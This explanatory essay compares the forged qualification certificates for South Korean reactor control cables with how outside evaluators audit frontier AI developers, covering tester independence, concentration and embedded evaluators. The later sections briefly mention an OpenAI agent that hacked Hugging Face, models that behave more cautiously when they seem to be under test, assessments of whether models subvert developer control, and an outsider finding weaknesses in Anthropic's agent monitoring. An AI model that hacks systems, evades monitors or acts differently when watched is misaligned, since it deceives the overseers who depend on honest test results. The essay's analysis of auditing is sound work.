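# What South Korea's Forged Nuclear Certificates Imply for AI Auditing

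## Tests, certificates and audits: the terms and the organisations

South Korea has 26 working power reactors, which supply about a third of the country's electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in South Korea*. Every reactor contains parts that have to work during an accident. Nobody can stage a real accident to test them, so the people who run and license the plants depend on records of laboratory tests and on certificates based on those records. *Application Status of Korean Equipment Qualification Accreditation Program*, by Cho and Shim, reports that many of these documents were false. In November 2012 the reactor operator told the regulator that suppliers had delivered 7,682 components with fabricated quality documents over the previous ten years. In May 2013 the safety papers for control cables at four reactors were also found to be false.

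The companies that build the most capable AI models also have outsiders test their products. Customers, insurers and governments want to know whether a model is safe but cannot examine it themselves, so they read what the testers and the companies publish. Engineers and AI researchers use several of the same words in different senses, so comparing the two fields requires care with vocabulary.

### One cable, from the factory to the reactor

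In an accident, the control cable carries signals from systems such as cooling to the control room (World Nuclear News, *New component issues idle Korean reactors*). If its insulation breaks down, the cable may short-circuit or give the operators a false signal.

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) owns and runs the reactors. It is a subsidiary of the electricity company KEPCO, in which outside investors hold 49% of the shares and the state holds the rest. When KHNP needs a part, it invites bids, picks a supplier and signs a contract. The supplier makes the part, asks a testing body to test it, and delivers the part with the papers. *Nuclear Procurement System* (Kim, 2015), a master's thesis at Seoul National University, describes this sequence. The supplier requests the test even though it has an interest in the part passing.

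JS Cable, a Korean manufacturer, supplied the control cable. *Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea’s nuclear mafia* (2020), an article in the campaign newsletter Nuclear Monitor, quotes the energy scholar Philip Andrews-Speed's reconstruction of the deal. KHNP decided in 2004 to buy such cable from a Korean company for the first time, and gave JS Cable the contract on condition that the cable met the required standards, so the sale depended on a test result.

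*Method and Experience of Equipment Qualification(EQ) for Cable in NPP* (Jeong, Bhang and Park, 2014), a paper from KHNP's own research institute, describes the severe tests that a cable has to pass. Engineers can calculate how fast heat ages the plastic insulation, so a laboratory first heats a sample to reproduce decades of wear in a much shorter time. It then exposes the sample to the radiation that the cable would meet in service and in an accident. Next, a chamber simulates a loss-of-coolant accident, in which the reactor's cooling water escapes and hot steam surrounds the equipment. The sample carries its normal load and voltage throughout, and the insulation resistance of a control cable has to stay above one megaohm. Finally, the staff bend the cable round a cylinder 40 times its diameter, put it in tap water and apply a high voltage for five minutes (80 volts AC per thousandth of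 an inch of insulation). A pass is meant to show that a cable at the end of a 40-year life could still get through a year of accident conditions.

The order and completeness of these steps matter. Jeong and colleagues cite American research in which many cables did well in the steam and then failed under water. They also suggest that aged samples are more likely than new ones to fail the accident test. A "pass" therefore means little without a record of how the laboratory prepared the sample.

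JS Cable chose Saehan TEP, a Korean testing firm, to do the work. Saehan TEP could not run the loss-of-coolant test, so it passed it to RCM Technologies, a Canadian testing company. The results then went to KEPCO Engineering and Construction (KEPCO E&C), another KEPCO subsidiary, which designs Korean plants and reviewed the suppliers' documents for KHNP. KHNP accepted the cable and had it installed in the reactors.

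The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission (NSSC) is the regulator that licenses reactors and can order them to stop. Its technical arm is the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS), an expert body with 626 employees, according to RCARO's *Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety (KINS)* (2023). Accounts differ on how far the NSSC's duties extended down the supply chain. Kim writes that the law required it to inspect suppliers and testing bodies as well as the operator. Andrews-Speed writes that until a 2014 amendment the law did not cover the safety standards of parts and left the supply chain to KHNP. Kim finished the thesis in January 2015, so the thesis may describe the amended law.

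Both the operator and the regulator could inspect the goods, at the factory and on delivery. An inspector can check a label, a dimension or a signature. But the qualification test wears out the samples, and the cable that goes into the plant is a different length of cable, which looks the same whether the samples passed or failed. So the result could travel only on paper:

- RCM Technologies handled the samples.
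- Saehan TEP relied on RCM's report for the accident test.
- JS Cable and KEPCO E&C relied on what Saehan TEP put together from it.
- KHNP relied on KEPCO E&C's review.
- The NSSC and KINS relied on KHNP's file.

Four organisations handled the result between the laboratory and the regulator. Each had a chance to change it, and some did. Kim points out that under International Atomic Energy Agency rules, an operator cannot hand its responsibility for safety to a supplier. For the cable, the company with that responsibility was three steps away from the people who had seen the samples.

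### The papers, and the bodies that vouch for them

A *test report* is a laboratory's record of what it tested, how, and with what result. *Equipment qualification* is proof, by test or by analysis, that a safety part will work under accident conditions such as heat, steam, radiation or an earthquake. Not every part needs qualification. Kim distinguishes qualification reports from the more ordinary "quality verification documents", which cover, for example, the chemical analysis of a metal, and from the extra checks that allow an off-the-shelf commercial item to be used in a safety system.

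A *certificate* states that an item meets a standard, and is usually based on a test report. A full report on the cable would show the oven temperature, the radiation dose and the resistance readings, and an engineer reading it could notice a missing step. The certificate replaces those details with a single statement that the cable meets the standard. *Attestation* is the broadest term, and covers any formal statement by one party that something meets a requirement, from a cable certificate to an accountant's opinion on a company's books.

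*Securing the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Hobbs, Naser and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes counterfeit items, which imitate someone else's product without permission, from fraudulent ones, which are misrepresented, often through falsified certification. The World Nuclear Association adds, in a report on counterfeits, that fraud can involve genuine equipment with a false test certificate. JS Cable's product was fraudulent in this sense, because the cable was the company's own but its test certificates were false.

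A *third party* is a body that neither makes nor uses what it assesses. Saehan TEP and RCM Technologies were third parties. KEPCO E&C was not, since it belonged to the same group as the operator that would use the cable. *Independence* also requires freedom from ties of money, career, friendship or access that could bias an assessor's judgement. A testing firm can be a third party and still depend on the manufacturer for its next order. When Kim interviewed regulators, operators, suppliers and testers in the summer of 2013, the two problems that stood out were the independence of the testing bodies and a shortage of staff to verify documents.

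*Accreditation* is formal recognition, by a body above the testers, that a tester is competent and impartial. The Korea Foundation of Nuclear Safety (KoFONS) began accrediting equipment testers in 2015, after the forgeries. According to Cho and Shim, auditors read the applicant's documents, visit the site, interview staff and executives, and look at the people, facilities, quality programme and test procedures, and then a committee decides. The accreditation lasts three years, with an inspection every year, and KoFONS can withdraw it if inspectors find forgery.

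Accreditation applies to the organisation that does the testing, while certification applies to the equipment. *Comparison of Domestic and International Equipment Qualification Certification Systems* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) compares KoFONS, which accredits testing organisations, with a voluntary programme of the engineering association IEEE, which certifies individual pieces of equipment. An accredited laboratory has shown that it can run a steam test properly, but not that it did so for a particular cable. Accredited bodies are not always third parties, because KoFONS also accredits manufacturers that test their own products. Foreign testers qualify some 30–40% of the safety equipment in Korean plants, and the law does not require them to hold KoFONS accreditation, so a laboratory in RCM's position would still not need it.

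### Evaluation, audit and assurance in AI

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to define the corresponding terms for AI. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best that exists. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have some stake in seeing the practice grow, but the definitions are careful and the paper cites a wide range of older industries.

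Brundage and colleagues use *verification* to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. They use *evaluation* for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation behind it. In practice, the word usually refers more narrowly to tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or how often it deceives its user. An *audit* is a systematic check of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. The frontier audits that Brundage and colleagues propose differ from most current testing because they include access to non-public evidence, such as training records, internal documents and interviews with staff.

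The roles line up with those of the cable only roughly.

| Role | The Korean cable | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | JS Cable | The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic |
| Tester | Saehan TEP and RCM Technologies | The developer itself, and outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research |
| Reviewer of the results | KEPCO E&C, for the buyer | Mostly the developer; now and then an outside auditor |
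| Government body | NSSC and KINS, with power over licences | The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test models |
| User who relies on the result | KHNP | Businesses, public agencies and individuals |

The two government institutes have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. They work more like a second laboratory than like the NSSC, which could and did order KHNP to shut down reactors. AI users are also in a different position from KHNP, a large engineering company that could, at least in principle, have asked for the raw test data. Someone choosing an AI model usually has the "system card", the developer's own report on the model and its risks. As in the Korean case, then, test results often reach the user through the maker. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards sometimes mention outside evaluators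 only in general terms, without naming them or explaining their methods.

The two fields differ most in what a test is for. The cable had a pass mark of one megaohm, which determined whether KHNP could use it. An AI evaluator often measures a capability without certifying anything. It may report only that a model completed a certain share of a set of hacking tasks. The developer then decides what the figure means for release, because agreed standards for passing or failing are still at an early stage. An evaluation of that kind produces no certificate to forge, but readers can still be misled if the developer limits what the evaluator may examine or publish, or if they mistake a measurement for an approval.

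A cable stays the same for forty years, but developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they write that most outside assessments are one-off snapshots.

*Assurance* is the justified confidence that tests, audits and certificates give to people who cannot check for themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of it for AI. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They judge that the best audits at the end of 2025 had reached this level, and they list a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider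 the top two levels not yet feasible. A doctored test report is such a deception, so on their scale the AI audits of that time could not have ruled one out.

South Korea's reactors had laboratory tests, outside testers, an engineering review and a regulator with real powers, yet false documents were still accepted. AI has fewer of these safeguards, and a few evaluators with close ties to the developers are becoming its main outside check. What, if anything, does the Korean failure imply about how much to trust these evaluators' findings?

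## How failed cable tests became passing certificates

JS Cable had trouble with nuclear standards before anyone tested a sample for the contract. *South Korea nuclear power* (Davis, 2014), an article for the American Nuclear Society, cites a Korea Herald report that the company failed twice in 2004 to obtain certification for nuclear parts, then immediately sold 5.5 billion won (about $5 million) of them. Andrews-Speed, quoted in Nuclear Monitor, writes that JS Cable bid for the work even though it could not make cable to the required specifications.

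Before signing the contract, KHNP could have checked whether the supplier was able to make cable that met the requirements, but it relied on the qualification test to find out. A failed test would therefore have hurt KHNP as well as the supplier, because KHNP would have had to find another supplier for reactors it was building.

Nuclear Monitor's quotation gives 2017 as the due date for the first delivery, which must be wrong because the regulator found the cable already installed in 2013. Prosecutors later suspected a manager of approving it in 2008, so 2017 may be a mistake for 2007.

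### What the accident test simulates

The cables control valves that cool the nuclear fuel or keep radioactive material from escaping in an emergency, according to SHINE's May 2013 news report *S. Korea idles 2 nuke plants after cable tests faked*. If the insulation fails, a valve may not open when an operator orders it to. Kim (2013) reported in the Korea Times article *2 more nuclear reactors pulled out of service* that each reactor contained about five kilometres of the cable. Designers normally guard against a broken part by installing a second one, but the second gives little protection if both depend on the same weak cable and are exposed to the same steam.

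Steam is not the only hazard to the cable in a loss-of-coolant accident. Sprays come on to cool the steam and wash radioactive material out of the air, and the spray water contains chemicals. Lim, Song and colleagues, in *LOCA Test of Class 1E Cables Using Modified LOCA Profile*, describe a Korean test facility that reproduces the temperature, the pressure and the chemical spray of a large accident of this type. ("Class 1E" is the engineers' label for safety-grade electrical equipment.)

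Korean industry already knew of these requirements when KHNP placed its order. *Consideration of characteristic for nuclear power plant cables* (1993) had set them out eleven years earlier, along with fire resistance.

Radiation gradually makes many plastics brittle, and brittle insulation cracks and lets moisture in. A sample that was not irradiated before the steam test therefore represents a new cable.

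### Twelve samples and one valid pass

The Canadian laboratory RCM Technologies tested six samples, and five failed. JS Cable then sent six more. Two of these passed, but nobody had exposed them to radiation first, so Andrews-Speed calls them illegitimate.

| | Samples tested | Passed on paper | Passed validly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original samples | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Replacement samples | 6 | 2 | 0 |
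| Total | 12 | 3 | 1 |

The regulator's figures agree with this. SHINE reported an NSSC statement that the cable had failed nine of 12 tests of how it would work in a loss-of-coolant accident. If each test was of one sample, those nine failures are the five from the original batch and the four from the replacements. The count would then be generous to the cable, because it still treats the two irregular results as passes.

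Excluding the two irregular passes, the cable passed one of at most ten proper tests. If JS Cable's other replacement samples had also not been irradiated, only the original six tests were valid, and four of the replacements failed an easier test than the standard required. The valid pass rate was therefore between one in ten and one in six.

Sending more samples after a failure is reasonable if the maker has found the fault and changed the product. Otherwise it only gives a weak product more chances to pass. Suppose each sample independently has a one-in-six chance of passing. The chance that at least one of six passes is 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67%. For twelve samples it is about 89%. Anyone who wanted to mislead a buyer could have reported only the passes, without inventing any figures. A reader needs to know how many samples the laboratory tested as well as how many passed.

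Later tests showed that the cable itself was faulty, not just its paperwork. JS Cable had also supplied Shin Kori 3 and 4, two reactors still under construction. In October 2013 KHNP announced that the cable there had failed both flame tests and loss-of-coolant tests, according to World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups*. These failures make it unlikely that RCM's results were one laboratory's mistake. The government said that an American company would supply the replacement, so KHNP returned to a foreign supplier nine years after deciding to buy domestically.

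### Who altered the results, and who asked for it

Official explanations of the forgery began with one person and widened over the following months.

On 28 May 2013 Lee Un-chul, the chairman of the NSSC, told reporters that investigators had found fabrication in some of the graphs and test results. According to Kim's newspaper report, Lee said that the Canadian laboratory, RCM, had found that some of the cable did not pass, and that an employee of the Korean testing firm had altered this result and presented it as RCM's own. The authorities had obtained RCM's original report only the week before and did not yet know why the employee had done it.

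This account has a gap even on the facts known at the time. JS Cable had sent a second set of samples, which it had no reason to do unless it knew the original ones had failed. When a later report showed every sample meeting the standard, the company could have seen that the report was false.

Within about a week, prosecutors had arrested the chief executive of Saehan TEP, whom they suspected of ordering the forgery, and the head of its testing department, according to The Korea Herald. They had also raided KEPCO E&C, the plant designer, which had given the doctored reports their final approval. The government removed the heads of both KHNP and KEPCO E&C, according to Ozharovsky's (2013) *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down over forged reactor cabling*, written for the environmental group Bellona. The dismissals show that ministers held the two companies responsible, but they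 are not evidence that either chief executive knew about the cable.

Prosecutors then took documents and hard drives from the offices of the operator, KHNP, a company spokesman said in a report carried by Fox News (2015). A court in Busan later issued an arrest warrant for a senior executive of the parent company, KEPCO. Prosecutors suspected that in 2008, as a deputy director at the Shin Kori plant, this executive had approved the cable despite knowing that something was wrong with its certificates. A subordinate had told them of the executive's part, and they doubted that the subordinate could have made such a decision alone. PiMagazine Asia's *KEPCO Senior Executive Arrested in Snowballing Nuclear Corruption Scandal* reported these suspicions before any trial.

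The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* reported that by August prosecutors had indicted officials at a testing company for faking safety tests. Prosecutors had also indicted officials at the designer on charges of taking bribes from the testers in return for accepting substandard parts.

According to Andrews-Speed's 2020 reconstruction, the initiative came from higher up, when KHNP instructed KEPCO E&C to make RCM's results acceptable. KEPCO E&C, Saehan TEP and JS Cable then agreed to modify RCM's reports so that all the samples appeared to meet the standard.

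The Supreme Court considered the affair in a civil case, when KHNP sued JS Cable and others for damages. Baek, in *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts*, reports that JS Cable had colluded with Saehan TEP and other domestic testing firms to falsify test reports, and that a criminal court had sentenced an adviser to the cable maker to ten years in prison. (Baek dates the collusion to 2013, which is the year of its discovery.)

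Collusion between the maker and the tester is well established and rules out the regulator's first account, which blamed a lone employee. The designer also clearly approved the false reports, though the accounts of bribery describe charges, not verdicts. The claim that KHNP ordered the falsification rests mainly on Andrews-Speed. The arrest of a former Shin Kori manager is consistent with that claim, but approving a cable with doubtful papers is less serious than ordering someone to falsify them.

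The civil case does little to settle whether someone at KHNP had asked for a passing result. KHNP appeared as the injured party, and its last appeal depended on whether the bad cable had delayed construction. The judges did cut the sum KHNP could recover, but they did so because the supply contract capped the suppliers' liability.

Bribery and instruction call for different remedies, so it matters which of these accounts is right. If the testers bought the designer's approval, stricter rules on gifts and payments might have prevented the fraud. Those rules would not address an instruction from the operator, which needs no bribe. KHNP and KEPCO E&C belonged to the same group, and Andrews-Speed writes that KHNP had undue influence over the designer. Even an honest engineer at KEPCO E&C would have had to refuse a powerful customer. Both may have happened, with KHNP pressing for a result and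 people further down taking money to supply it.

On Andrews-Speed's account, three of the organisations that stood between the laboratory and KHNP's file worked together, though on paper they were separate safeguards. Once the three had agreed on the answer, a false report could get past all of them. If each had instead worked alone and let through one false report in ten, and their errors were unrelated, only one false report in a thousand would have got past all three.

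### The tip and the shutdowns

The false papers went undetected for about five years, if the approval dates from 2008. According to Ozharovsky, the NSSC said it had been investigating falsified test reports since the beginning of 2013. It began examining this cable in late April, after an anonymous tip, and had proof about a month later.

The commission ordered Shin Kori 2 and Shin Wolsong 1 to shut down. It kept Shin Kori 1, already down for maintenance, out of service and withheld the operating licence of the new Shin Wolsong 2. Ten of the country's 23 reactors were then offline for various reasons. World Nuclear News reported that the government expected summer demand of 79,000 megawatts and generating capacity of about 77,000. The government considered rolling blackouts. The three reactors that had been in service before the discovery restarted only after KHNP replaced their cable.

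By October prosecutors had indicted 100 people in the wider scandal over false safety documents, including a former chief executive of KHNP and a vice president of KEPCO, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. A national recheck of such documents was under way by then.

### The suppliers who forged certificates on their own

The wider scandal had begun with much cheaper goods. Cho and Shim record that KHNP began searching its own stores for unqualified items in September 2012. By November it had told the government that eight suppliers, seven of them reportedly Korean and one American, had forged some 60 quality certificates. The certificates covered 7,682 components delivered since 2003.

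World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates* reports that there were about 230 types of parts, including fuses, cooling fans and power switches. The ministry in charge said they were not critical to safety. The parts were worth about 820 million won ($782,500) in total, or roughly $100 each, and each forged certificate covered 128 of them on average. Most had gone into two reactors at Yonggwang, which KHNP shut down while it replaced the parts. A KEPCO executive played down the effect on safety and called the affair "an ethical failure."

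No testing firm seems to have helped these suppliers. They put the name of an overseas body on most of the certificates without its knowledge. The ministry did not identify the body, which was one of twelve such organisations whose approval KHNP accepted.

Also, many of the parts may have worked. The ministry said that 95% of them came from factories in Europe and the United States, and World Nuclear News mentions no failed test. The forged certificates for these parts hid the fact that nobody had done the required checks, so the quality of the parts was unknown. With the cable, a laboratory had done the check and found that most of the samples failed. The people who approved the false report concealed these failures, which at least some of them had already read about.

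### Forging a tester's paper, and forging with the tester's help

An investigator can expose the two kinds of fraud in different ways. When a supplier forges a certificate, the organisation named on it has no record of issuing it, so one enquiry to that organisation is enough to reveal the forgery. The organisation also has good reason to answer truthfully, since someone is misusing its name. The Korean suppliers still got away with it for up to ten years because nobody asked the organisations named on the certificates.

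Asking the issuer to confirm a certificate does not work when the issuer is part of the fraud. Saehan TEP had compiled the cable report itself. If KHNP or the NSSC had telephoned to ask whether the document was genuine, the firm's managers could have said yes, because the signature was real even though the contents were false. Cho and Shim treat the two cases separately for a similar reason: in the cable case, the testing bodies themselves had falsified the qualification report.

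Luck played some part in exposing the cable. Saehan TEP had no steam chamber, which made it a poor choice of tester, and it had to send the accident test abroad. As a result, a true copy of the results existed in Canada, in the files of a company that had not joined the scheme. Once the authorities had that copy, they only had to compare two documents to prove the fraud. If Saehan TEP had owned a steam chamber, the honest results might have existed only in its own files, where its managers could have altered or destroyed them. Investigators would then have needed a confession or a new test on fresh samples.

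The same distinction applies to reports on AI models. A developer that misquotes an outside evaluator in a system card risks an objection from the evaluator, if the evaluator's contract leaves it free to publish. If the evaluator has agreed to the softer wording, asking it for confirmation won't reveal the change, and a sceptic needs the original results from someone who took no part in the agreement. Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards do not name their outside evaluators, so readers cannot ask those evaluators to confirm the results, a check that would have caught the Korean suppliers.

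## How few testers there are, and why the number matters

Saehan TEP sent the cable samples to Canada because it had no steam chamber for the accident test. In August 2020, seven years after the scandal, only two organisations in South Korea were accredited to run that test. AI developers also have few outside assessors to choose from, and Brundage and colleagues call for the number of assessors to grow rapidly. But more testers would mean more competition for clients, which studies of car inspections and credit ratings suggest can make testers lenient.

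### Measuring concentration

*Concentration* is the degree to which a few providers do most of the work in a market. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They take each provider's share of the market in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one tester scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Two equal testers give a score of 50² + 50² = 5,000, and four equal testers give 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives extra weight to large testers. If one of four testers does 70% of the work and the others do 10% each, the index is 5,200, slightly higher than for two equal testers. Under the US competition authorities' 2023 merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

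A tester's dependence on one client is a separate problem from having few testers, though people sometimes confuse the two. A market of fifty equal testers scores only 200 on the concentration index, but if each works for a single client, any of them could lose its whole income by failing that client's product. The index also misses ties between firms, such as the common ownership of KHNP and KEPCO E&C.

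### South Korea before and after the reform

When the forgery took place, the shortage was worst among buyers. KHNP ran the country's power reactors, so a Korean laboratory that fell out with KHNP had no other domestic operator to work for. The suppliers hired the laboratories, but KHNP decided whose reports to accept. Only one company, KEPCO E&C, designed the plants. An index of testing firms would not have shown how few operators and designers there were.

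The number of recognised testers grew after the scandal. KoFONS, the foundation that accredits them, inspected nine in 2016 and 29 in 2019, and 34 held accreditation by August 2020. Cho and Shim's breakdown by type of work is less encouraging.

| Type of work | Accredited bodies | Lowest possible HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Any type | 34 | 294 |
| Seismic analysis | 25 | 400 |
| Loss-of-coolant test | 2 | 5,000 |
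| Flame test | 1 | 10,000 |

The index is lowest when all the bodies do equal amounts of work. Cho and Shim do not report the actual shares, so the true figures may be higher.

Seismic analysis is a calculation that a firm can do with engineers and software, but a loss-of-coolant test needs a chamber that can hold hot steam under pressure. Pumps, valves, and equipment exposed to a burst pipe also had only two testing bodies each. Every other field had fewer than eight.

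The 25 firms that can calculate the effects of an earthquake are no help to a cable maker that cannot find a steam chamber for a loss-of-coolant test. JS Cable's product failed both loss-of-coolant and flame tests in 2013, and in 2020 these were among the tests with the fewest accredited providers.

The table leaves out foreign laboratories, so suppliers have more choice than it shows. But the accredited manufacturers that test their own products may not accept work from anyone else.

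### Who assesses the AI companies

Until recently, AI developers controlled most of what outside assessors could publish about unreleased models. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that assessors needed its approval to publish results from pre-release testing. OpenAI also had the final say on what went into its system cards.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let outsiders work inside them with access comparable to that of their own risk teams, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Such assessors are called *embedded evaluators*.

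Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from the non-profit METR had started to receive such access. The team's six members use company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information that it defined in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls within one.

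These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under the earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting company Accenture, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR, and narrower rights to publish. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Accenture's work with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc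 (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, though it considers pooled or government funding better.

OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcements at length, showing that the assessors have different assignments.

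| Developer | Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks from the company's models, including how far AI speeds up its research | Six staff; no veto; redactions within set categories |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Attacks on models, alignment, safeguards | Less access and narrower publication rights than METR |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Biological risks | Less access and narrower publication rights than METR |
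| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six staff for four months; two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar faults | Six weeks; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
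| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce, one of the assessors, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI's assessors are therefore only partly embedded by the usual definition.

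If each row of the table counts as one unit of work, METR has two of the seven units and the index is about 1,840, barely above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. But this figure is misleading in the same way as the Korean total of 34 testers, because most of the assessors do different work. Someone who wants a second opinion on how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research cannot get one from SecureBio. There is more overlap at OpenAI, where METR, Apollo Research and Transluce will all look for deceptive or subversive behaviour, though in different evidence.

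METR's work also extends beyond these two contracts. With the cooperation of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, it studied what AI models could get away with inside those companies, as 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes. A flaw in METR's methods could affect what the public knows about all four companies at once.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are two more testers that do not need the developers' money. But American oversight still depends on the companies' cooperation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes that oversight as voluntary and reports that organisations are racing to become the accepted evaluators.

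Demand for testers is about to grow. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

### Nobody to contradict the tester

If two testers examine the same product and one reports a failure, the other cannot easily hide it. With only one tester, readers have to accept its judgement or have no judgement to rely on.

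METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can happen even when the tester is honest. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

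According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A second team might therefore have interpreted the same evidence differently without either team making a mistake. Readers cannot tell how much METR's conclusions depend on its own judgement.

METR used its freedom to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Readers now have the developer's and the assessor's opinions on the threshold, but no third organisation has published a view based on the same evidence.

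The records that exposed the Korean cable fraud came from RCM, a laboratory that was Saehan TEP's subcontractor, not its competitor. Competing firms can contradict a test result only if they have seen the evidence or can repeat the test, so the firms that lost the bid for JS Cable's order would have had nothing to compare with the false report.

Repeating a test is often harder with AI than with a cable. KHNP could cut new samples from the cable at Shin Kori 3 and 4, which failed when tested. An outside researcher usually cannot obtain the unfinished version of a model that an assessor saw months earlier. Even for a released model, reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out (reported by EconoTimes).

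### Blind spots that several testers share

A second tester adds less than one might expect if it uses the same method as the first. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and the standard method cannot detect 10 of them. If each tester also misses one in nine of the other 90 through ordinary mistakes, each misses 20 faults in total.

If two such testers made unrelated mistakes, only about four faults would get past both. But because they share a method, both miss the 10 faults it can't detect and about one other, so about 11 get through. A third tester reduces the number to just over 10, and adding more testers who use the same method can't bring it below 10.

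AI evaluators have shared at least one blind spot of this kind. Outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI agent hacked that company, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Ten evaluators who all tested the final version would have missed it too. Apollo Research sells this kind of work, so it benefits if developers give evaluators earlier access, but that doesn't affect whether its argument about timing is correct.

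Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In August 2026 Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that some older models revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. If a model recognises professional evaluators in general, hiring more of them will not show how it treats everyone else.

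The testing methods are also unsettled. Cotra (2026), who helped lead METR's four-company study, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

Nuclear engineers accept a shared method because decades of experiments support it. Every laboratory puts a cable through the same ageing, radiation and steam steps, so a buyer can compare the results. Solaiman wants AI evaluators to be more consistent because different methods make their results hard to compare. But if they standardise before they know which methods work, they may all miss the same problems. For now, a second AI evaluator is most useful if it uses different evidence or a different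 technique from the first. Goodfire, for example, studies a model's internals, while Apollo Research and METR mostly study its behaviour.

### Too much work for too few people

When testers are scarce, they may run out of time. Transluce has six weeks to review a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests, its safety documents and a large number of transcripts. In an earlier exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. This shows that one expert can find a lot, but also that some weaknesses had gone unnoticed until an outsider had time to look.

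Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. A team without someone who understands how engineers prepare the training data, for instance, can't audit that work. Chiodo also told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because they mainly need to talk to people. On this view, a team of six is small for a company that builds frontier models. Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff to be a real check on the company.

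The agreement between the six companies will stretch the available staff further. If each company took one team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people. That is not many for an ordinary consulting business, but METR and Apollo Research have so far put 12 people into the two teams whose size is known, and these people already have work. Companies can also hire less specialised auditors. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI for clients, and its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations leave out important matters, such as how often a model writes software with security flaws.

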